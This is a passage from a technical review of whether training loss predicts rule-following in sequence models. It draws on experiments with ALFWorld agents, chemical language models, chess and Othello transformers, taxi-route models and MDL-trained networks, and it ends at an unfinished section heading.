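They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. They added a small set of parameters and trained these for up to 50 epochs on about 1,700 successful demonstrations by a scripted expert. The training tasks included cleaning an object and putting it away. The tests included new tasks of the same kinds and tasks of kinds absent from training, such as heating or cooling an object before putting it away.

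Validation loss was usually lowest within the first few epochs and then rose steadily, but success on both familiar and new kinds of task could keep improving much later. The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, where some of the best checkpoints came near the end of training.

The improvement wasn't steady, and some late checkpoints did much worse than the checkpoints around them. The test set contained only 73 tasks of familiar kinds and 61 of new kinds. With 61 tasks, the standard error of a single success rate can be as high as 6 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. The experiments don't show that an untrained small model would follow the same pattern on a board game or a bracket language.

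### How a few confident errors raise the loss

Part of the explanation may be overconfidence. Loss has no upper limit, so a few tokens with extremely low probabilities can outweigh improvements everywhere else. Suppose a task has one correct token at each position, and compare an early and a late checkpoint:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where the top token is wrong | 10% | 5% |
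| Probability of the correct token when the model is right | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the correct token when the model is wrong | 0.2 | 0.00001 |
| Average loss in nats | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The late checkpoint makes half as many errors as the early one, but its loss is 60% higher. Almost all of that loss, 0.58 of the 0.59 nats, comes from the 5% of positions it gets wrong. At each of these, it gives the correct token a probability of 0.00001, for a loss of 11.5 nats. At the other positions, the loss has fallen from 0.22 to 0.01 nats.

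Repeated training on the same data can make a model overconfident. Once the model predicts a training token correctly, raising that token's probability further still lowers the training loss. This further training can also make the model more confident in its wrong predictions on held-out examples. Ni and colleagues offer overconfidence as one plausible explanation for their results, but they did not test it separately.

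The late checkpoint is better under both greedy decoding and plain sampling. When sampled, it gives the correct token 94% of the time, compared with 74% for the early checkpoint. But if a checker can reject wrong answers and the model can try again, the early checkpoint may be more useful. With ten attempts at each one-token answer, the early checkpoint succeeds on 99% of questions, because it still gives the correct token a 20% chance when its first choice is wrong. The late checkpoint stays at 95% because it almost never produces the correct token on the remaining questions, a weakness that is reflected in its higher loss but that a single attempt doesn't reveal.

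Changing the temperature can show how much of the loss comes from excessive confidence. It doesn't change which token ranks first, so the error rates stay at 10% and 5%. If there are only two possible tokens at each position, the best temperature is about 0.6 for the early checkpoint, which lowers its loss from 0.36 to 0.33 nats, and about 2.4 for the late checkpoint, which lowers its loss from 0.59 to 0.37 nats. This removes most of the difference between the checkpoints, although the late one still has the higher loss.

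Overconfidence can also raise the loss where the model makes no error. Suppose an object could be in either of two cabinets, and the demonstrations open each one first half the time. A model that gives each action a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives one cabinet 0.99 and the other 0.01 has an average loss of 2.31 nats, even though either choice is reasonable. This could account for part of the rise in ALFWorld, where the loss measures agreement with the expert's actions but success depends only on finishing the task. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues don't separate the loss on such choices from the rest, so their results can't show how much this effect contributed.

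In a rule-governed task, an evaluator can make this separation by plotting the loss at constrained positions on its own. If loss rises only at positions with several legal tokens, the model's choices have become less varied or match the data less well. If it rises at constrained positions while the rule error falls, the model is probably making its remaining errors with more confidence.

A program that generates training data can supply new examples at every step, as it did for Gopalani and Hu's sums. Training and validation loss are then nearly identical, and the model can't overfit by memorising a fixed set of examples. Collections of human chess games or known molecules are limited, so models usually make repeated passes over them, and validation loss may start to rise while the model is still improving.

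## Comparing different models by their loss

Checkpoints from one training run share test data, a tokenizer and an architecture. Two models from different papers may share none of these, and each difference can change the loss without changing how well either model follows the rules. Once the evaluator removes these differences, loss usually separates good models from bad ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar models breaks fewer rules.

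### Making two losses comparable

Comparing two models by their loss requires testing them on the same data. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained the same 32-million-parameter design on several collections of molecules. Its loss was 25.6 bits per molecule on MOSES, a narrow set of drug-like molecules, and 51.5 on the much more varied ZINC-22. They scored each model on held-out molecules from its own collection, so the gap mainly reflects how varied the collections are. The alpha-score corrects for this kind of difference in games with known probabilities, but nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real molecules, so the same correction isn't available for them.

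A notation can also change the test set if it cannot encode some of the molecules. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared five notations, including SAFE, which writes a molecule as a series of fragments. On one benchmark, the SAFE models could be scored on only 3,409 of the 4,113 test molecules. SAFE had the best score on that benchmark, but Xu and colleagues disregarded that score because of the missing molecules.

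The two models also need the same tokens, or a loss that doesn't depend on them. Balaji and colleagues wrote the same molecules in several ways and trained a 32-million-parameter model on each:

| Encoding | Tokens per molecule | Bits per token | Bits per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES, basic symbols | 47 | 1.02 | 48.1 |
| SMILES, frequent sequences merged | 25 | 1.86 | 46.4 |
| SAFE | 53 | 0.95 | 50.2 |
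| SELFIES | 155 | 0.33 | 50.9 |

SELFIES has the lowest loss per token and the highest loss per molecule, because it divides each molecule into many predictable tokens. Merging frequent sequences has the opposite effect. Only the last column allows a fair comparison.

Xu and colleagues argue that they can compare losses per token across notations because all five share one vocabulary, but the same molecule can still take more tokens in one notation than in another. At their largest compute budget, the fitted loss is 0.435 nats per token for FragSeq, another fragment notation, and 0.575 for SMILES. If FragSeq needs more than 1.32 times as many tokens as SMILES for the same molecule, its loss per molecule is higher.

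Even the loss per molecule can mislead if one dataset spells each molecule in several ways. Choosing at random among ten spellings raises the lowest achievable loss by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, even though the molecules are the same.

The evaluator must also count loss at the same positions for both models. The choice of positions is called the loss mask. In the a-and-b language, the model that can't count has an excess loss of 2.04 nats per string. The end token contributes 1.20 of those nats, so a mask that leaves out end tokens hides more than half of the excess loss.

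Some architectures normally read part of a sequence and predict the rest. Balaji and colleagues gave one of these only a start marker, so it had to predict the whole molecule, as the other models did.

Losses can sometimes be compared even when the test data differ. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained the small version of GPT-2 on ordinary English and on English with every sentence reversed. Reversal loses no information, so a perfect model would have the same loss per sentence on both. GPT-2's loss was up to 2.25 times as high on reversed text. If reversal left the number of tokens roughly unchanged, the model had learned reversed English less well. Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, and LSTMs showed little difference between ordinary and reversed English.

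### Perplexity and legal chess moves

Some of the best evidence that loss can rank models by rule-following comes from chess. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained the same transformer design on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games, with three variants for each amount of data. The first saw only the moves. The second sometimes saw a letter naming the type of piece before a move during training, but never during testing. The third always saw the letter in both.

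They calculated perplexity per move, so the extra letters did not change the unit. For the variant with occasional letters, they also excluded the letters from the possible predictions.

To test legality, they used 1,000 positions from later in the game, after 51 to 100 moves. The model received the earlier moves and the starting square of a piece, and its most probable destination had to be legal. The piece was either the one the player actually moved or any piece that could legally move:

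| Training games | Piece letters | Perplexity per move | Legal, piece actually moved | Legal, any movable piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Never | 23.6 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 15,000 | Sometimes | 15.9 | 88.4% | 80.4% |
| 15,000 | Always | 16.2 | 87.0% | 78.8% |
| 50,000 | Never | 11.6 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 | Sometimes | 10.4 | 94.9% | 87.9% |
| 50,000 | Always | 10.0 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 200,000 | Never | 7.7 | 97.7% | 91.9% |
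| 200,000 | Sometimes | 7.4 | 97.0% | 93.1% |
| 200,000 | Always | 7.2 | 98.2% | 95.2% |

The nine models form 36 pairs. In every pair, the model with lower perplexity chose legal moves more often when the test used any movable piece. This was true of 34 pairs when the test used the piece actually moved.

Both exceptions involve models trained on the same number of games. Their losses differ by only about 0.04 nats per move, and their legal-move rates by 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points. With 1,000 positions, each rate has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points, so chance could explain both exceptions. Perplexity ranked all 27 pairs with different amounts of training data correctly on both tests.

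These models all have the same architecture. Toshniwal and colleagues also tested other architectures, for which they report legal-move rates but not perplexities. They do report how often each model's top prediction was the destination the player chose. Like loss, this measures how well a model predicts real games.

With 50,000 games, an LSTM predicted the actual destination 32.0% of the time, and the Reformer, a transformer that saves computation by approximating attention, did so 32.4% of the time. The LSTM's top choice was legal in 73.8% of positions and the Reformer's in 86.4%, so the LSTM's top choice was illegal nearly twice as often despite their similar accuracy.

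The gap is sometimes smaller. An LSTM trained on 200,000 games predicted the player's choice 45.2% of the time and had a legal-move rate of 93.4%. For a standard transformer trained on 50,000 games with occasional piece letters, the figures were 45.9% and 94.9%.

### Why similar losses reveal little about validity

The formula for excess loss explains why loss works better for models that are far apart. Let A and B be two models, $L_A$ and $L_B$ their expected losses per complete output on the same valid data, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ their validity rates under plain sampling. Let $K_A$ and $K_B$ be the KL divergences from the data to each model's valid outputs alone. The loss floor is the same for both models and cancels out:

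$$L_A-L_B=\ln\frac{v_B}{v_A}+(K_A-K_B)$$

The logarithm is the part of the difference due to validity. The rest depends on how closely the valid outputs match the data. In chess, this includes how well the model predicts which legal move a player will choose.

For poor models, validity can account for a large part of the loss. Raising validity from 33% to 90% lowers the loss by 1.0 nat per output, but raising it from 95% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats, or about 0.001 nats per token for a typical SMILES string. A slight difference in how well two models match the mix of valid molecules can easily outweigh this last gain.

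More training data often improves both parts of the loss, so validity rises as loss falls across a wide range of models. But among models with nearly equal losses, one may follow the rules better while another predicts the choice among legal outputs better. In an extreme case, the two a-and-b models both have a loss of 2.65 nats, but one has 100% validity and the other has 54%.

### Molecular models with lower loss

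Xu and colleagues trained 300 models with 1 million to 650 million parameters and found that loss depended predictably on their size and training data. For a model with P parameters trained on D tokens, they fitted this curve:

$$L(P,D)=L_\infty+k_P P^{-\alpha}+k_D D^{-\beta}$$

The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. For SMILES, α is 0.017 and β is 0.43, so doubling the parameters reduces the middle term by 1.2%, while doubling the data reduces the last term by 26%. The fit's average error was 0.008 nats per token.

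The constant $L_\infty$ is the loss that the curve approaches, which isn't necessarily the entropy of the data. Xu and colleagues note that it also includes the effects of architectural limits and imperfect training. Subtracting it from a model's loss therefore doesn't give the excess loss needed to guarantee a validity rate.

Their results on validity are much less informative. They trained a 1-million-parameter SMILES model for ten passes through 100 million tokens. After the first pass, 93.7% of its molecules were valid. From the second pass on, validity varied between 95.1% and 96.8% with no clear trend, while the loss generally kept falling slightly.

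The published figures are consistent with a sample of 1,000 molecules after each pass. The standard error would then be about 0.6 percentage points, enough to explain all the variation after the second pass. The model may have kept improving slightly, but the test could not have detected it.

Xu and colleagues conclude that validity levels off too early and depends too much on sampling settings to show whether larger models are better. That is a good reason not to rank models by a small validity test, but loss still doesn't measure validity. If 4% of outputs are invalid, a better model could still produce far fewer invalid ones. Moku and Ju's 53,000-parameter model had higher validity than a GPT ten times its size, so parameter count can't replace a validity checker either.

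Xu and colleagues tested whether lower loss was useful by adapting 400 checkpoints to nine tasks in predicting molecular properties. On all three tasks with numerical answers, such as solubility, errors fell steadily as the models grew. On Tox21, a toxicity benchmark, the scores for several notations peaked at 16 million parameters and then declined. These results support using loss to choose a model for predicting properties, but none of the nine tasks tests whether the model writes valid molecules.

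#### Lower loss without better samples

Balaji and colleagues found that lower loss did not always make generated molecules more like real ones. They trained models on SMILES strings from PubChem, a large public database. Increasing model size from 5 million to 32 million parameters lowered the loss from 54.1 to 48.1 bits per molecule, but the Fréchet ChemNet distance rose from 2.8 to 5.1, meaning the generated molecules matched the data less well. They generated 30,000 molecules per model with plain sampling, which makes the comparison more reliable than one based on 1,000.

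On the smaller MOSES and ChEMBL collections, loss and distance fell together. As models grew from 0.5 million to 32 million parameters, the distance dropped from 1.82 to 0.14 on MOSES and from 3.13 to 0.22 on ChEMBL.

The PubChem result may occur because a few unusual outputs can greatly increase the distance while adding little to the loss. A model that gives 5% of its probability to unusual molecules and is otherwise perfect has an excess loss of 0.05 nats per molecule.

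The largest model, with 1 billion parameters, had a loss of 45.0 bits per molecule, 9.1 bits (6.3 nats) lower than the 5-million-parameter model's. If validity accounted for the whole difference, at most 0.2% of the smaller model's molecules could be valid. That is implausible, because more than 93% of the molecules from Xu and colleagues' 1-million-parameter model were valid. Most of the improvement must therefore come from better predicting which valid molecules occur in the data.

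The models' internal values also suggest that they learn validity early. Balaji and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these values to distinguish valid from corrupted strings. The classifier's performance reached 90% of its eventual improvement once the models had trained on 0.1 tokens per parameter, about 0.5% of the full training run. Predictions of physical and chemical properties, such as molecular weight, took 15 times as long to reach that point. Recognising corrupted strings is probably easier than avoiding rare errors while writing, so this doesn't show that the models could generate valid strings equally reliably.

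Balaji and colleagues also trained each model further to design molecules for particular goals, using a program to score every attempt. Across 22 tasks, the total score rose only from 16.45 for the 5-million-parameter model to 16.68 for the largest.

Xu and colleagues object to judging models by tasks of this kind because the scores may depend more on the search method and the definition of the goal than on the original model. Balaji and colleagues partly agree, saying their benchmarks mainly measure how efficiently the further training uses the scoring program. The flat scores are still useful for designing molecules this way, because they show that a larger model may bring little benefit, but they don't show whether it follows chemical rules better.

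### When the correct network isn't the best by the training objective

The comparisons so far have been between trained models. In 2024, Lan and colleagues asked whether training would favor a perfect model if it reached one. For the a-and-b language, they hand-built a perfect network, an LSTM with three memory values.

One memory value in the LSTM goes up by 1 after each a and down by 1 after each b. When it returns to zero, the network gives the end token a probability of 1. Weights of 127 or more keep the gates, which control what enters and leaves memory, almost fully open or closed. With smaller weights, the count would gradually drift.

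Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. They chose the network with the lowest validation loss, which had been trained with early stopping. They also examined the best network trained without early stopping.

They scored the networks under four objectives. The first was the ordinary training loss. The next two, L1 and L2, add a penalty for large weights to that loss, a common way to limit memorisation of the training data. L1 adds the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by a constant λ, and L2 does the same with their squares. The fourth, minimum description length (MDL), adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions.

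The table gives the lowest value of each objective that they found at or near each network, with λ at 0.1. Accuracy is for the network itself, on strings with up to 1,500 of each letter:

| | Perfect network | Trained, early stopping | Trained, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Loss plus L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Loss plus L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
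| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |
| Test accuracy | 100% | 77.3% | 65.0% |

The ordinary loss slightly favours the least accurate network, which gains by fitting chance patterns in the finite training sample.

L1 and L2 penalties give the perfect network a much worse score because it needs large weights to count exactly. Changing λ wouldn't help, because the trained networks predict the training data about as well with much smaller weights. They score better unless the penalty is negligible, and then the objective is effectively the ordinary loss.

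MDL favours the perfect network because it penalises complicated numbers rather than large ones. The code writes each weight as a fraction, with a sign, a numerator and a denominator. A weight of 2/5 takes 13 bits, 127 takes about 19, and 0.02234 (1,117/50,000) takes 57. L1 and L2 would penalise 127 far more heavily than 0.02234 because they depend on a weight's size.

Lan and colleagues tested whether the perfect network was also a minimum of each objective by changing its weights along two random directions and scoring the resulting grid of 2,601 networks. The perfect network had the lowest score under MDL, but under L1 and L2 the network with the lowest score was a different one with lower test accuracy.

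This is strong evidence against L1 and L2 here, because one less accurate network with a better score shows that the perfect network isn't the optimum. The evidence for MDL is weaker. An LSTM of this size has about 100 weights, so two directions cover very little of the space. A faulty network elsewhere could have an even lower MDL score, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Testing minimum description length on more languages

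A year later, Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six artificial languages and used MDL to search for networks. Ordinary training can't minimise MDL, because the number of bits needed to write a weight as a fraction jumps as the weight changes, which leaves no usable gradient. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score better. The starting population for each search included a perfect or nearly perfect network.

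The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the loss floor when the search could change both the weights and the structure:

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | Loss alone, size capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
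| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Simplified English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The negative value is possible because the test set covers only part of the language. In all six languages, the MDL network had the highest training loss of the four networks and the lowest test loss, so choosing the network with the lowest training loss would never have picked the one with the lowest test loss.

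Ordinary gradient training produced smaller errors. Abudy and colleagues could run this test on only three languages, again starting from perfect or nearly perfect networks. Without a weight penalty, the test loss rose by no more than about 0.2% of the floor. With L1 or L2 penalties, it rose by up to about 4%. The large errors under loss alone in the table may therefore depend on a search method that ordinary training doesn't use.

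Using MDL also takes a lot of computation. Each genetic search ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. Abudy and colleagues list only one random seed for the searches, and they did not test transformers.

They measured success by test loss rather than with a checker. For the bracket languages, the test strings had at most ten symbols, although training strings could have as many as 200. A network could score almost perfectly on this test and still fail to match brackets correctly in longer strings.

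## Testing whether the rules hold on unusual inputs

Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same common situations in similar proportions. A model can score well on them with a method that fails on other inputs. To find out whether the model has learned the rules, an evaluator also has to test it on legal inputs that rarely or never occur in the training data.

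### A guesser that is almost always legal

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect-4 that continues until the board is full. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and the only rule is that they may not use a full column. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a model gives every column a probability of 1/7 whatever the earlier moves were.

This model has no information about the board, but any move it makes is legal until a column fills up. Each column can hold 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%, of possible boards. The model's loss is ln 7, or about 1.95 nats per move, which is close to the minimum of about 1.92 if the players in the data choose at random among the open columns.

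Generating complete games would reveal this model's errors, because its chance of making all 7,000 moves legally is about one in 94 billion. But some models with serious faults also pass that test. The taxi models nearly always wrote valid routes, but two of the three usually failed once an evaluator forced a few detours.

The next-token test misses such faults because two boards can have the same legal moves now and different ones later. If the first column contains 996 discs on one board and 997 on another, and no column is full, all seven columns are open on both. The quickest way to tell the boards apart is to drop four discs into that column, since the fourth fits only on the first board. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules if it allows exactly the legal tokens after every legal prefix, but being right after 99% of prefixes gives no similar assurance.

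### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that compare the continuations a model allows after two prefixes. Two prefixes lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. In the a-and-b language, `a a b` and `a a a b b` lead to the same state, because each needs one more b and then the end token. `a a b` and `a a a b` lead to different states. The only legal next token after either is b, but after that b the first string must end and the second needs another b.

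The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two prefixes that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses prefixes that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the right continuations after each. A model allows a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above a threshold ε, which Vafa and colleagues set at 0.01.

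In symbols, let R(s) be the set of continuations that the rules allow after a prefix s, and M(s) the set that the model allows. For prefixes $s_1$ and $s_2$, let $B_R$ be the set of shortest continuations that the rules allow after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. "Shortest" means that removing the last token would leave a continuation allowed after both. $B_M$ is the same set for the model. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|B_M\cap (R(s_1)\setminus R(s_2))|}{|B_M|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|B_R\cap (M(s_1)\setminus M(s_2))|}{|B_R|}$$

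Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real under the rules, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. If the two prefixes lead to the same state, there are no real distinctions, so compression precision is 1 if $B_M$ is empty and 0 if it contains any continuation.

An evaluator needs to test both compression and distinction. The a-and-b model that can't count allows either another b or the end token after every b, so for prefixes ending in b it has perfect compression but a distinction recall of zero.

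### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on routes through a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The first training set contained the shortest route for each taxi trip. The second contained the routes that were shortest with random delays added to the streets. The third contained random walks, which take a random legal turn at each intersection.

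| Training routes | Training tokens | Parameters | Next-token test | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 89.3 million | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with delays | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Besides the next-token test, Vafa and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the current intersection from a model's internal values. It was right 91% of the time for the shortest-route model, 92% for the model trained with delays and 99% for the random-walk model. An evaluator who had seen only these two tests would not have expected the low compression scores.

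The random-walk model had the most training data, but that probably isn't the main reason it scored better. The model trained with delays had 14 times as many tokens and 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-route model but scored about the same. Random walks include legal turns that no efficient route would take, so they contain much more information about which streets exist.

The other two models have low distinction scores partly because of their training data. A perfect model of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The test would count that turn as one the model treats as illegal, so even a model with zero excess loss could have low recall. A model can't lower its loss by distinguishing illegal turns from legal turns that never occur in the data.

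This objection doesn't explain the random-walk model's compression score of 0.50, because its training data contain all kinds of legal turns. Vafa and colleagues also gave the two prefixes in each pair the same length, so a perfect model would treat them identically. However, the test is strict, because it samples 30 continuations after one prefix and fails the pair if the model rejects any of them after the other. If every continuation had the same independent chance of rejection, a 2.3% chance would be enough to produce a score of 0.50.

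The scores also depend on the threshold, ε. Lowering ε to one in a million raised the random-walk model's compression precision to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because many illegal turns then exceeded the threshold. With ε at 0.1, distinction recall was 1.00 and compression precision was 0.16. No threshold that Vafa and colleagues tried gave high scores on every measure.

### Detours

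The detour test needs no threshold. The model writes a route with greedy decoding, and at each step a program may replace its chosen turn with another legal one. The program either picks a legal turn at random or picks the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. It always leaves a way to reach the destination in under 100 directions. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

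| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, random detours | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with delays, random detours | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest, least likely turns | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with delays, least likely turns | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
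| Random walks, least likely turns | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

A typical shortest route has about 39 directions, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of routes would include at least one. The shortest-route model's validity fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

The earlier guarantee that a low excess loss implies a minimum validity rate doesn't apply to detours. It covers outputs sampled from the model under the same conditions as the data, but after a detour the model has to continue from a prefix that the data may never contain. Training on shortest routes determines very little about how the model continues from such a prefix.

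Changing the start and end points also lowered validity. When Vafa and colleagues chose pairs of intersections at random instead of from the models' test data, 75% of the shortest-route model's outputs were valid, compared with 65% for the model trained with delays and 80% for the random-walk model.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether these errors were occasional slips by a model that otherwise has an accurate map. They wrote a program that builds a map from a model's routes and adds a false street only when a route can't be explained without one. The map it built from the random-walk model's routes had streets in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. A second map, built from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random slips.

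### Othello games from tournaments and from random play

The choice of training data mattered just as much in Othello. Li and colleagues had trained transformers known as Othello-GPT in 2023, one on championship games and one on synthetic games, and Vafa and colleagues tested both:

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, no detours | Valid games, 1% detours | Valid games, 10% detours |
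|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The detours in this table were random legal moves. Without detours, both models completed every game legally, so the validity rate alone would not have shown a difference between them. Championship players avoid weak moves, so their games give a model trained on them little evidence about whether a move that never occurs is illegal or merely bad.

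Much larger language models showed a similar gap on logic puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But its compression precision was only 0.21, because it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected the same statement after another set with the same meaning.

### Chess games steered towards errors

A detour program chooses legal moves without checking whether they are likely to cause an error. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for errors directly. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample shows that a model isn't sound.

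They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each on chess games written as lists of moves. Some training sets contained random legal games, and others contained games by people or chess programs. Each model then played Black against an attacking program, starting from 1,000 different ten-move openings in its training data. Before each move, the program tried every legal option for White and looked up the highest probability the model gave to an illegal reply. It played the option for which that probability was largest:

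$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\;\max_{b\ \text{illegal}}\;p(b\mid s,a)$$

Here, s is the game so far, a is White's move, and b is Black's reply. The attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or ends the game before it is over.

The table compares two models trained with ordinary next-token prediction. The first row gives the share of their moves that were legal in held-out games, and the other rows give the share of games in which they failed. Two figures for the human-game model are approximate because they come from rounded differences.

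| | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in held-out games | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| Failures when White plays the model's most likely legal move | 17% | 29% |
| Failures when White plays at random | 67% | 11% |
| Failures when White plays the model's least likely legal move | 52% | about 7% |
| Failures when White searches for errors | 97% | about 39% |

The two models perform almost identically on held-out games, but searching for errors made one fail in nearly every game and the other in about two fifths. Playing the model's least likely legal move is the same method as the stricter detours in the taxi experiment. It was less effective here than random play, so a model that performs well on detours may still have faults that a search can find.

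The model trained on human games looks safer partly because the openings were familiar. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attack after 60 random legal moves, 30 by each player, the model's failure rate rose to 86%. They suggest that a model trained on sensible games tends to steer play back towards positions like those in its training data, which is harder after a random opening.

Many failures come from ending the game too soon. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the search caused an illegal move in 45% of games and a false ending in 50%. In a separate test on finished games, that model put the end token after the final move and nowhere else only 68% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on human games. Most of those human games ended early, often by resignation, but models trained on games that always reached a proper end did no better on this test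 unless their games were random.

#### Longer games

No training game had more than 150 moves, and many models suddenly became unreliable beyond that length. This was especially common in models trained on large datasets to give equal probability to every legal option instead of predicting the next token. On human games, such a model had a loss about 1 nat per token higher than a model trained to predict the next token, but it made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.15%. It would therefore do very well in a test limited to games of normal length, even if it became unreliable in longer ones.

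Some of the high attack rates reflect failures in long games. With ten million random games, the search succeeded in 99% of games against the equal-probability model and 97% against the ordinary model. But games against the equal-probability model lasted an average of 81 moves after the opening, compared with 52 for the ordinary model. Balogh and Jelasity's plot of failures by move number shows this difference much more clearly than the final success rate does.

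#### What a board probe can show

Some models were also trained to predict the contents of every square alongside the next token. When the training data was ten million random games, the added probe identified the contents of squares with an accuracy that rounds to 100%, but the search still made the model fail in 98% of games. Having information about the board inside the model therefore wasn't enough to make its moves legal.

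Balogh and Jelasity found further evidence that the two predictions were largely independent. When they chose White's moves to cause as many probe errors as possible, the attack was often weaker than random play. They note that earlier studies of Othello-GPT found a causal connection between the board a probe detects and the moves the model predicts, so this result may not apply to every game. Either way, an accurate probe is poor evidence that a model follows the rules.

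### Legal moves from unfamiliar positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Their 270-million-parameter transformer takes a description of the current position as input, without the earlier moves. They trained it on about 525 million positions to predict the move that Stockfish, a strong chess program, rated best.

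Before training, they removed positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. A position with three white queens is one example. They then tested the model on positions of this kind and on others that ordinary chess can't produce:

| Positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or two bishops on the same colour | 99.6% |
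| Game positions with more pieces of one type than usual | 97.2% |
| Game positions with two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% |
| Rearranged starting positions from Chess960 | 96.5% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% |

Mészáros and colleagues did not block illegal moves, so these rates reflect the model's unfiltered output. The model's four errors on the unfamiliar puzzles all involved pinned pieces, which can't move because that would expose their king to attack. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 of those puzzles.

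The model also played complete games. In ordinary chess, 99.92% of its moves were legal. The rate was 99.36% in Chess960, which rearranges the pieces behind the pawns at the start, and 95.96% in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar positions after a pawn promotion may explain the model's illegal moves in ordinary games. Only 0.29% of the positions the model faced in those games were unfamiliar in this way. To account for the full 0.08% rate of illegal moves, it would have to move illegally in more than a quarter of these positions, which is about ten times its error rate on such positions in the test. Most of its illegal moves therefore probably occurred in familiar kinds of positions.

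A later version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026), again describes the model's rule-following as robust and its strategy as more limited.

#### Whether the two chess studies conflict

The studies differ in what the models had to do and in how the researchers scored them:

| | Balogh and Jelasity | Mészáros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
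| Parameters | 86 million | 270 million |
| Input | All moves so far | Current position |
| Unusual inputs | Games steered by an opponent | Unfamiliar sets or arrangements of pieces |
| Main score | Games with at least one failure | Single moves that are legal |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the results are scored. If a player makes 40 moves per game with the same risk of error on each, a legal-move rate of 99.36% means 77% of games contain no illegal move. At the Horde rate of 95.96%, only 19% would. The position-based model isn't sound under Balogh and Jelasity's definition either, because it sometimes makes illegal moves in ordinary chess.

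A model that receives only the moves has to work out where every piece is, and an early mistake can affect the rest of the game. This isn't a problem if the model receives the current position each turn. Mészáros and colleagues show that a model given the position can apply the movement rules to many unfamiliar boards, but they don't test whether it can keep track of a game from its moves.

The results are compatible because a model can choose legal moves in most unfamiliar positions and still have faults that an opponent can find. Neither study ran the error search against a position-based model, so it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from tracking the board and how much from the search itself.

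### Correct answers with invalid working

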